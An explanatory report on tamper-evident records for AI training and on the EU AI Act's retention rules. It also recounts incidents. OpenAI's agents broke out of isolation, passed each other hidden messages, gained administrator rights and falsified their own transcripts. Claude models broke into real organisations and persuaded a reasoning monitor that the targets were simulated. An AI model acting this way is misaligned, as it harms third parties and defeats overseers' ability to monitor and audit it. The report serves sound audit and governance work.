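Rekor, the public log behind Sigstore's model signatures, also serves ordinary software. Sigstore lists the package collections Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central among its users. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* describes a redesign that adopts the cheaper file-based storage and builds witnesses into the log. An intruder who steals a publisher's login can still create a valid entry, so publishers have to watch the log for signatures they did not make.

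According to Sigstore's documentation, the public Rekor service has an availability target of 99.5%, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. A training program that depended on the service would need to queue its hashes during an outage, and the developer could alter the queue until the service returned.

The Go checksum database is a log of hashes for code written in Go, a programming language from Google. When a programmer downloads a new module (a package of reusable code), the `go` program compares its hash with the log, so everyone who asks for a given version should get the same files. Google also logs the hashes of the Go compiler and related tools.

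Ayer, who does not work for Google, has audited this log since 2020. His program looks for inconsistent answers and for modules with two hashes, and it now also rebuilds the Go tools from source. *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (Ayer, 2025) reports that all 2,672 builds since version 1.21.0 matched the logged hashes, after the removal of Google's signatures from the macOS versions. Ayer had to make an exception for a version that Google released by mistake, because nobody can remove its entry from the log. Training lacks this combination of a public log and an exact rebuild.

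The log protects programmers only if their own software checks it properly. In August 2026, the Go team fixed a flaw that, according to OSV's *GO-2026-6179* (2026), affected all earlier versions. The flaw let a malicious download server forge up to two of the files that make up the tree and pass off altered code as genuine, and nobody could detect this by examining the log. In May, Go (2026) had announced a fix for a different way around the same check. An auditor of a training log should therefore not rely on a checking program that the developer supplies.

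A log also preserves bad content unchanged. The security company Socket reported on a Go module with a hidden backdoor, which Google's download service kept supplying for over three years. Anyone who reviewed the public source on GitHub saw clean code, because the backdoor remained only in the stored copy, which was also the evidence of the attack.

### Apple's log for AI inference

Apple has run a log of this kind for an AI service since 2024. The service, Private Cloud Compute, handles requests that are too demanding for iPhones and other devices to process themselves. Apple records the hashes of each production release of the server software in a public append-only log and publishes the software images for researchers to inspect.

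When a server starts, its security chip measures the software and signs the result. Before sending a request, a phone checks that the signed measurement matches a logged release, and it encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it. To run altered software that kept users' requests, Apple would have to either log that software, where researchers could find it, or break the hardware protection.

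Apple's log covers inference, the use of a finished model, and provides no evidence of how Apple trained the model. But it does show that an AI provider can commit publicly to the software it runs without disclosing its users' data. The log is effective largely because phones will not connect to unlisted servers. A developer could build a similar rule into its own systems, so that no machine would load a checkpoint for further training or release without a valid inclusion proof. Certificates may also come to require logging. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that makes public logging part of the certificate itself.

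### Write-once storage

A log can prove that a developer has altered a grader's input, but it cannot bring the original back. Write-once storage addresses that problem. The large cloud companies all sell it, partly for financial firms whose regulators demand it. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, has two modes and a separate hold:

| Setting | Who can remove the protection early |
|---|---|
| Governance mode | Any user to whom the account's administrators have given a special permission |
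| Compliance mode | No user, including the account's owner; users can extend the date but not shorten it |
| Legal hold | Has no end date; any user with the right permission can lift it |

Microsoft and Google let an administrator test a retention policy and then lock it, after which nobody can shorten it. Only the strict settings are of much use for preserving evidence against the developer itself. Governance mode protects against careless staff and a model with an ordinary engineer's permissions.

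Even in compliance mode, Amazon deletes the files if the customer closes the account, normally after a grace period of about 90 days. A developer could therefore destroy a locked archive by closing the account that holds it, although an auditor would notice the loss. Google's system blocks the deletion of a project that contains a locked archive, but an administrator with sufficient rights can remove the block. It is safer to keep a copy in an outside party's account, such as an escrow agent's.

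If the developer encrypts the archive with its own key, destroying the key makes the locked files unreadable, which has much the same effect as deleting them. The developer also chooses each file's retention date, and a seven-day lock on a graded episode does not preserve it for an audit nine months later.

The lock applies to one version of a file. An engineer can upload a corrected version under the same name, and most programs will then show the new one, but the original remains stored. An auditor should therefore ask for every version. Amazon's servers set the upload time, so the auditor gets a date the engineer did not choose. Such a date is weaker evidence when the developer also runs the cloud service, as Google does.

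### Commitments for training runs

As of 7 October 2026, no frontier developer appears to publish commitments for its training runs, or to have announced that it deposits them with an outside party. NVIDIA and IBM sign finished models. The write-once storage in OpenAI's guidelines would leave the archive with OpenAI. Meiklejohn and colleagues have proposed that developers commit to their training data in a form that would later let them prove whether a given item was in the committed set.

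A developer might be anchoring its logs without telling anyone, since a 32-byte hash in a public blockchain attracts no attention. Such an anchor would prove little if the developer revealed it only after a dispute began, because the developer could have anchored two versions of the log and revealed the more convenient one. To rule this out, the developer would have to announce at the start of the run where its anchors will appear.

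Certificate logs cost little to run, so cost does not explain why training logs lack outside anchors. Symantec started logging all its certificates because Chrome would otherwise have warned users about them. By contrast, no customer or regulator currently rejects a model because its training log has no outside anchor.

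## Case reports of training records at AI developers

No frontier developer publishes commitments to its training records, so the fullest public examples come from open projects. Closed developers have mostly shown their records under pressure from a court or after an accident.

### Published logbooks

In May 2022 Meta released the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters that it had trained on 992 chips the previous winter. The logbook has more than 100 pages of notes by the engineers on duty. Meta reported in its paper on the model that hardware faults led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Several times the loss shot up, and the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They also tightened the limit on the size of each update and briefly switched to a different optimizer, which did not help. The starting configuration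 does not show any of these restarts or changes.

An outsider can therefore reconstruct what the engineers changed, in what order and often why. They cannot replay the run, because Meta described its training corpus but did not publish the assembled version.

BigScience, an international group of researchers, trained the similarly large model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer between March and July 2022. It kept a public file of "chronicles" and published its training metrics online during the run. One or two chips failed in a typical week, and each failure erased an hour and a half of work on average because the software saved a checkpoint about every three hours. Anyone could have copied the chronicles in April and compared them with the July version to see whether earlier entries had changed. Meta released its logbook after the run, so readers have to trust that nobody edited it before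 publication.

The Allen Institute for AI went further with Olmo 3, which it released in November 2025 with up to 32 billion parameters. It published the training data, code, metrics and checkpoints from each stage, including post-training. The repository for earlier Olmo versions includes a short program that returns the exact text of any training batch. With these materials, an outsider could try to replay segments of training, as Jia and colleagues proposed, or read the code that assembles the graders' inputs.

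Marin, a project led from Stanford University, publishes its training decisions. Researchers open a public page on GitHub for each experiment before they run it, state what they expect, and link the code and the live metrics. GitHub sets the date of the page, so the researchers cannot backdate it as they could a commit. Marin's account of its 8-billion-parameter model from May 2025 describes several changes to the data mixture during the run. Its 32-billion-parameter model, from later that year, had repeated jumps in the loss during training. After several smaller repairs failed, the team restarted from a checkpoint at around step 80,000 with a changed architecture. A configuration file for the finished model would show only the new architecture, so a reader could not tell from it that roughly the first 80,000 steps had used a different one.

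These four projects show that a developer can keep a readable account of manual changes during a large run. However, they had little reason to falsify anything, and nobody has audited their logs against an independent source. The largest model has perhaps a sixth of the parameters assumed earlier for a frontier model, and only the two newer projects did much of the reinforcement learning or post-training that the claim about graders concerns.

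### Deleted data in the copyright cases

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, partly on two collections of books called Books1 and Books2, which made up about 16% of the training mixture. OpenAI deleted both in 2022, and the deletion became public in May 2024, when a court unsealed filings in a case brought by the Authors Guild, a writers' association. OpenAI's lawyers said the company had stopped using the collections and the two researchers who assembled them had left. They also said OpenAI still had the rest of the GPT-3 data and offered access to it.

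The authors wanted to know which books were in the collections, but the remaining data could not show this. A hash of each book, recorded in 2020, would have let them check copies from other sources, though only byte-identical files would have matched. In November 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about why it had deleted the collections, including some with its lawyers. She found that OpenAI had given up the right to keep the messages secret by first saying it deleted the collections because they were not in use and later withdrawing that explanation. OpenAI said it would contest the order.

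In the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company gave the newspaper's experts two virtual machines to search its training data. On 14 November 2024, after the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers erased search results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but the folder structure and some file names were gone. According to the newspaper's lawyers, the experts could no longer use the recovered files to tell where its articles appeared in the training data, and had to redo about a week's work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspaper's side had requested, and denied that any files were lost.

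The training data survived, so the experts could repeat their searches. But the case shows that a record can lose much of its value without its labels. An auditor would have the same problem with a folder of graded episodes that lacked file names, because nothing would connect an episode to a run. An append-only log that paired each file's hash with its name and run would have made the labels easy to restore.

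On 13 May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. These logs recorded what ChatGPT had written to its users, including in conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order covered most consumer accounts and much of the traffic from software developers, but not the versions for large companies and universities. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In January 2026 Judge Stein upheld a further order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

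The preservation order applied only from the day it took effect, so it did not recover conversations that OpenAI had already erased. It also covered records of a model's use rather than its training. A court that wanted grader inputs from a frontier training run could likewise find that the developer had deleted them long before anyone sued, which would be lawful unless a rule required the developer to keep them.

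### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

Investigators work better with records that a developer has kept for its own purposes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

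METR had a copy of the message store, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. It also had about 1,300 agent transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this gave it an incomplete view, so for the third visit OpenAI provided a second set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. It found these with a simple search for agents that had used the message store.

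To estimate how much was still missing, METR took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that it held slightly over 90% of the activity itself. METR could do this check only because two systems had recorded the same events. An auditor of a training run could similarly compare, for example, the grader service's own log with the stored episodes.

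The transcripts contained only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct when each action occurred within the time and computing power available, so METR estimated the times and tested its estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. This work would have been unnecessary if the software had logged each action with a timestamp.

Ordinary repairs had destroyed other evidence. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage of the package store, and on 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which wiped all earlier messages. METR saw only one transcript from before that date and relied on OpenAI's word that it was missing no critical steps. Restarts of the agents' machines also removed pieces of many transcripts. Some agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of them. OpenAI copied the message store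 on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that ran it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the messages but could not rule it out. With a countersigned tree head from 13 July, METR could have determined whether any message written by then had been changed.

Most transcripts were too long for people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. METR searched them with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of the searching agents overlooked a large amount of data while drawing an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. METR also says it cannot rule out that the model misled it. Complete records are of limited use to an auditor if the only practical way to search them is with a model the auditor has reason to distrust.

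OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, while METR's private version had over a hundred. METR states that the published version omits nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it notes in the text. METR had no access to the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack.

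The inquiry also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that investigators should ask whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it. Investigators could not determine this from the transcripts of the attack and would need the training episodes and rewards from months earlier.

### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

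OpenAI's disclosure of the attack led Anthropic to review its old files. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July with 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. Within a day, Anthropic had found three break-ins at real organisations, the earliest from April. The test machines should have been offline, but they had an internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. In the most serious case, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

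Anthropic had kept the evidence for three months without anyone noticing what it contained. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed either. Without the transcripts, probably nothing would have been discovered, since no victim had complained and the models' makers had no other reason to look.

In a second post, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic explains that its first search was incomplete because the AI agent it used to pick out the relevant transcripts had missed a set with internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling records for METR. It contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

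Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning episodes. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for traces of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as bad or worse. This is reassuring about the first pass, which is a mechanical test, but somewhat less so about the second, in which a model judged the conduct of closely related models. According to the same post, one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads the models' reasoning, would have missed the break-in by Claude Mythos 5 because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too.

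The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report incidents begin when a company knows of them, and that this case shows how much work it takes to find out. That is fair, but the work came from searching years of archived transcripts at a time. Checking each transcript as it arrived, only for a public web address, would have flagged a possible incident in January.

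Keeping the models as well as the transcripts allowed Anthropic to correct its account of the incidents. In July it had written that they were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, largely because Claude's reasoning kept calling the internet a simulation. It was also cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped when it realised that its target was real. Researchers later restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model continued its attack in most of the repeats, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said it believed.

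METR could not run this experiment at OpenAI because it had transcripts but not the model. An auditor who wants to know why a model acted as it did needs the exact checkpoint. In the January case, that was an early version that a developer would normally have no commercial reason to keep.

Anthropic also tried to trace the behaviour back to training by examining its released models and their training data back to the Claude 4 series. It found the same biased reasoning in some reinforcement learning transcripts, with the model interpreting evidence in whichever way favoured its task. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding this reasoning. Anthropic found no single cause. This is one of the few published cases in which a developer has used stored episodes to test a claim about what its training rewarded. METR will be able to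 examine the case to some extent under a signed agreement that gives it access to transcripts from beyond the dates of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The access lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

### Training rules broken by mistake

Anthropic gives its fullest account of its graders' access to the chain of thought in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it does not train against monitoring of the chain of thought, with two exceptions. First, it deliberately filtered some fine-tuning data, taken from older models' transcripts, with a program that could read the reasoning. Second, the technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small group of science and mathematics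 problems.

Anthropic says that the error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but its 8% figure refers to Mythos Preview. The Redwood review gives 8% for all three models and seems to have applied the figure too broadly. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the public report has a redaction for intellectual property directly after the sentence that names the other two models.

The incident was not the first. Redwood Research lists two earlier ones:

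| Model | What happened | Where Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Oversight had access to the reasoning, apparently because staff were unclear whether to prevent it | Pilot risk report |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A separate error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | The model's system card |

The larger error persisted through the training of two models and into that of a third. Anthropic found the smaller error during that time, so it knew that this kind of mistake was possible. Its training monitoring did not help because it checks the model's behavior for cheating, and the fault lay in what the reward code could read. In a test, the monitoring reliably caught about 90% of the cheating methods that staff tried on it.

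Redwood Research, which acknowledges that it is guessing about events inside the company, estimates that reading 100 random grader inputs would have exposed the error in a few hours, provided the reader had been told what to look for. This sample would probably have missed the smaller error. Redwood Research suggests checking the end of training more heavily, since the last episodes may have a disproportionate influence on the model. It also proposes changing only the reasoning in a stored episode and rerunning the reward code to see whether the score changes, which doesn't require anyone to read the inputs. Like re-grading stored inputs, this test detects only influence, so a grader that received the reasoning but ignored it would pass.

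Outside reviewers have contributed somewhat to these disclosures. Redwood Research credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up the Opus 4 case. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published five months after the model's release, drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) did the same for Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a revised report on 3 March, three weeks after the first version, and METR expected the public text to be updated to match its content. Such a reviewer can assess whether a company's statements are consistent and whether the public version omits anything important, but would need the reward code or the grader inputs to find an error in that code.

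In its post about Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping the chain of thought out of training, and cited how openly OpenAI's models described their intention to misbehave. OpenAI later scanned its past training runs and found that it had not always kept the chain of thought out. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored about 1.5% of episodes. The models' candour was therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI had trained them.

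OpenAI argues that the damage was small, citing two comparisons. First, graders with access to the reasoning disagreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without access disagreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. Second, a measure of how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and got the same result for this measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

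*A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a case that both comparisons would miss. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader penalized it only in those. That is about 15 episodes per million, too few to shift an average, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. A search of the stored episodes could show whether this happened. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought it unlikely but could not share their reasons.

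In a first draft, the reviewer complained that crucial information was missing, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions before it published. OpenAI still left out the total amount of reinforcement learning, which it treats as a commercial secret. The reviewer needed that figure to judge whether such a small exposure could matter. The Redwood review concludes that the published case is "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

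## What the law requires developers to keep

Anthropic and OpenAI could search their old reinforcement learning runs because they had chosen to keep the transcripts. Deleting the transcripts would probably not have broken any AI law. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to require frontier developers to document how they train and test their models, but these rules mostly concern descriptions of training and let developers decide whether to keep the raw logs.

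A developer's documentation might include the sentence "During reinforcement learning, automated graders scored the model's final answers." An employee can write that sentence before the run, during it, or the day before a regulator asks. An auditor could test whether it is true using the raw logs, which are the resolved configurations, grader inputs, rewards and checkpoints.

### Documentation under the EU AI Act

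The European Union's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Act calls a company that puts one on the market a "provider". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the chapter has applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text with the July 2026 amendments.

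Under Article 53(1)(a), a provider must draw up technical documentation of the model, keep it up to date, and hand it over when the AI Office or a national authority asks. (The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.) The documentation has to cover the training and testing process and the results of evaluations. Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum content, which includes:

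- the design of the model and of the training process, with the training methods, the key design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is designed to optimise for
- the data used for training and testing, with its type and origin, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, and the number of data points
- the computing power used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption

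Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe how they evaluated the model, how they tested it against deliberate attacks, and how they adapted it through alignment and fine-tuning. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that today's frontier models exceed.

The entry on what the model is designed to optimise for comes closest to covering the claim about graders. A developer that answered it fully would describe its reward signals, and might state that the graders read only the task and the final answer. But the entry concerns the design of the training, so an accurate answer can miss errors in how the training was carried out. Anthropic's reward code mistakenly had access to the model's reasoning in 8% of episodes, and documentation based on the design would not have recorded this.

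The next table applies the Act to the records that a training run leaves behind.

| Record | What the Act requires of a model provider |
|---|---|
| Code | No duty to keep it, though the Commission can request access to source code |
| Training configuration | A description of methods and key design choices |
| Data manifest | A description of types, origins and selection, and a public summary of the training content |
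| Checkpoints | Nothing for intermediate ones |
| Metrics | Total computing power, training time and energy |
| Graded episodes and grader inputs | Nothing |
| Approvals | The reasons for key design choices, but not who approved them or when |

The Commission can change this without reopening the Act, because Article 53(6) allows it to amend Annex XI as technology develops. It could add an entry on what graders can see. It is less clear whether it could use the same power to require raw logs, because Article 53 covers only documentation. Article 53(5) allows the Commission to lay down measurement methods so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable", but it singles out the entries on computing power and energy.

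### Who has to keep the documentation, and for how long

Article 53 contains no retention period. It requires current documentation, and an employee who keeps a document current will normally overwrite the old text.

Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Developers based in the EU, such as Mistral, need no representative, so the Act sets no retention period for their documentation.

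The representative's copy is the closest the Act comes to having developers deposit records with an outsider. A representative that received each version as the developer finished it could later show whether the text had changed. Some representatives are separate businesses, but the Act does not require independence, and a large developer can appoint its own European subsidiary. Article 54 also does not specify whether the representative must keep earlier versions or only the latest one.

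### Logs of high-risk systems

The Act does require logs in another chapter, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement. The providers of these systems have four duties that resemble the ones an auditor of training would want:

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 11 | Draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date |
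| 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically over its lifetime |
| 18 | Keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Keep the automatic logs for at least six months, if the provider controls them |

The logs required by Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act record the system in use. For example, logs for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the result. They would contain nothing about how the model inside the system was trained, so an auditor could not use them to find out what the graders saw.

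The documentation rules for these systems come a little closer to requiring raw records. Annex IV, which lists what the Article 11 documentation must contain, includes test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Annex XI, which covers general-purpose models, does not list these. The signers choose the date, but their signatures at least identify who is responsible for the test.

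Article 18(2), in the high-risk chapter, also requires each member state to decide how the documentation stays available if the provider goes bankrupt before the ten years are over. The chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent rule. The trustee of a bankrupt frontier developer could stop paying to store the documentation, and only the representative's copy would remain.

These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, gives 2 August 2028 as the new start for systems built into products. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to late technical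 standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

A frontier developer can come under the high-risk chapter if it offers a high-risk system itself. If another company builds one from the developer's system, that company becomes the provider, and the developer must give it enough technical documentation to assess compliance. The developer can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

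### The Code of Practice on model documentation

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills in some of what Article 53 leaves out. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while others must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply.

Measure 1.1 of the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), in AGORA's text, requires signatories to complete their documentation by the time they place a model on the market. They must update it when something relevant changes and keep previous versions until ten years after the model's release. This closes the gap in Article 53 that would let developers overwrite earlier versions. If a developer changed its description of the graders in September, it would also have to keep the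 January version.

Measure 1.1 does not require anyone outside the company to hold that January version. According to an introductory note, reproduced on an unofficial site (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), developers send information meant for the AI Office only on request, and a request covers only what is strictly necessary at the time. A developer could therefore rewrite the January version before the first request arrives, and no outsider, except perhaps the representative, would have a copy to compare.

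The documentation is also short. According to the Future of Life Institute, the headings in the Code's standard form include training methods, the reasons for design choices, datasets and energy use. The form suggests a few hundred words for describing the training process. That is reasonable for a regulator who supervises dozens of companies, but it is too short to record 10,000 versions of a run's configuration.

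Measure 1.3, the only rule about integrity, requires signatories to control the documented information for quality and integrity, retain it as evidence of compliance and protect it from "unintended alterations". The Code encourages them to follow established protocols and technical standards but does not specify any.

An unintended alteration would be, for example, an engineer's careless edit or a damaged file. The Future of Life Institute paraphrases the measure as protection from unauthorised modification, which would also cover changes by intruders. Neither wording clearly covers a manager with full access rights who deliberately rewrites a paragraph before an audit, because that change is both intended and authorised. Such an edit would seem to break the separate duty to control integrity, and handing over the result would seem to be misleading. But a developer could meet the measure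 with restricted editing rights and regular backups, and neither would let an outsider detect the manager's edit. A tamper-evident, append-only log with outside anchors goes well beyond what Measure 1.3 requires.

When the Commission published the list of signatories in August 2025, Meta had refused to sign and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither had committed to keeping earlier versions or to preventing unintended alterations.

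### The Code of Practice on safety records

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) applies only to models with systemic risk and includes two record-keeping rules.

Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep all relevant information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. For example, a document written in August 2026 about the break-in that Anthropic discovered that month, which took place in January, would have to be kept until at least August 2031.

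The duty covers only what a company gathers for this purpose. It does not cover transcripts of an incident that nobody has noticed yet, so Measure 9.4 would not have stopped Anthropic from deleting them in the spring. In their recital on incidents, the drafters acknowledge that the information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of an incident, and argue that companies must therefore keep track of it beforehand. The Code does not extend this reasoning to training runs, though it applies there too, since OpenAI and Anthropic both learned of their graders' access long after the episodes in question.

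Measure 10.1 has two lists. The first consists of detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how the model fits into larger systems, the safety evaluations and the safety mitigations. Signatories must retain this documentation for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. The second list, which follows the ten-year requirement, covers the processes, measures and key decisions that form part of the company's risk assessment and mitigation, and the reasons for choosing particular practices. Signatories must "keep track of" these, but need not hold them in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks.

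It is not clear whether the ten-year retention period applies to the second list. The word "documentation" in the retention sentence could cover everything in the measure, but the order of the paragraphs suggests that it refers only to the first list. On that reading, records of key decisions, which are on the second list, would have no retention period.

Suppose a research lead agreed in a chat message in March to let graders see full transcripts for one group of tasks, and the AI Office asks about such decisions in October. Under Measure 10.1, an employee may then search the company's chats, tickets and meeting notes and write a summary. This is not backfilling if the company presents the summary as an October document. But the summary will contain only what the employee found and thought relevant. If the chat system deletes messages after 90 days, the March decision will be missing even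 though nobody acted dishonestly.

The flexibility is reasonable because decisions in a large company are scattered across many systems, and a second, formal record of each one would take time and might soon diverge from the original. The rule would be less open-ended if signatories had to keep the original messages for a fixed period and attach them to the summary. The audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues, in which the approver makes an entry at the moment of approval, would satisfy Measure 10.1 and also produce a contemporaneous record.

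Samwald and colleagues expect safety evaluations to be reproducible but set no comparable expectation for training runs. A company can show that an evaluation is reproducible by, for instance, securely giving the AI Office the evaluation data, code and documentation. Their definition of insider threats includes hostile operations by AI models, but their security measures protect models against theft and unauthorised access. OpenAI's advice to keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage goes further by protecting the records from the models.

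Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must send the AI Office a safety and security report on it. The signatory must also give the Office unredacted access to its safety framework within five business days of approving a new version, with a changelog, a version number and a date. The Code doesn't require developers to include the current root of their training log in the safety report, but doing so would give the Office a dated commitment to the whole training record.

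### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider has drawn up and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It could probably obtain a sample of a developer's stored grader inputs to check the documentation. It could not obtain inputs the developer had already deleted, and the deletion would probably have been lawful. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend deletion, because a developer that keeps more has more to hand over.

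If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* contains the detailed rules and entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The AI Office's access can extend to the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and the system's internal state during use, up to everything that the provider's own employees can access. This is broader than the access that OpenAI gave METR in the summer of 2026, when METR could not examine the main model.

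These powers mostly concern the model as it exists on the day of the evaluation. The regulation does not mention training logs, datasets or intermediate checkpoints, and it has no rule on how a provider must keep its training records or prove they are genuine. Access to everything an employee can reach would include grader inputs only if the developer has kept them.

The regulation is more precise about how to submit documents to the Commission. A sender must sign each digital document with a qualified electronic signature, a type backed by a supervised certificate provider. If the Commission cannot verify the signature, it treats the document as not received. The date of receipt is the day the Commission acknowledges the document, and the developer cannot replace it after that. However, the signature does not show that a log existed on the date written in it.

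The Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' access to the model, so that the provider cannot learn what they test. A later auditor could mistake any resulting gap in the provider's log for a deletion. The provider can avoid this by recording the Commission's order in its append-only log before the pause and adding a second entry when logging resumes.

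Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The fines cover intentional or negligent breaches of the Act, including incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request. An employee might, for example, wrongly tell the AI Office that graders had never seen the reasoning. That error might be neither intentional nor negligent if the employee had properly searched the records first, but it would be harder to defend if they had not looked.

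Developers can lawfully delete some records while the Commission can still fine them. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, not counting time spent before the EU's Court of Justice. If a developer gives a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission could fine it as late as October 2036. By the end of 2031, the developer could lawfully have deleted its incident records from 2026. Model documentation must be kept for ten years, so the developer could delete the documentation of a model released in January 2026 in January 2036, nine months before the deadline for a fine.

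### The first requests for information

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month, probably on 24 August. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. His firm acts as a representative for providers, so he was well placed to know. The legal news service Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent the requests that week.

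The first of two sets of requests asked developers about safety and security, including how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that developers of some of the most advanced models had received requests, but she did not name the developers. She said the Commission had not sent requests to others because it had already been in close contact with them.

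The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content or had not responded to informal questions about copyright. Such a summary shows roughly where the data came from, but not whether it included a particular book, which the authors in the case about OpenAI's deleted book collections wanted to know.

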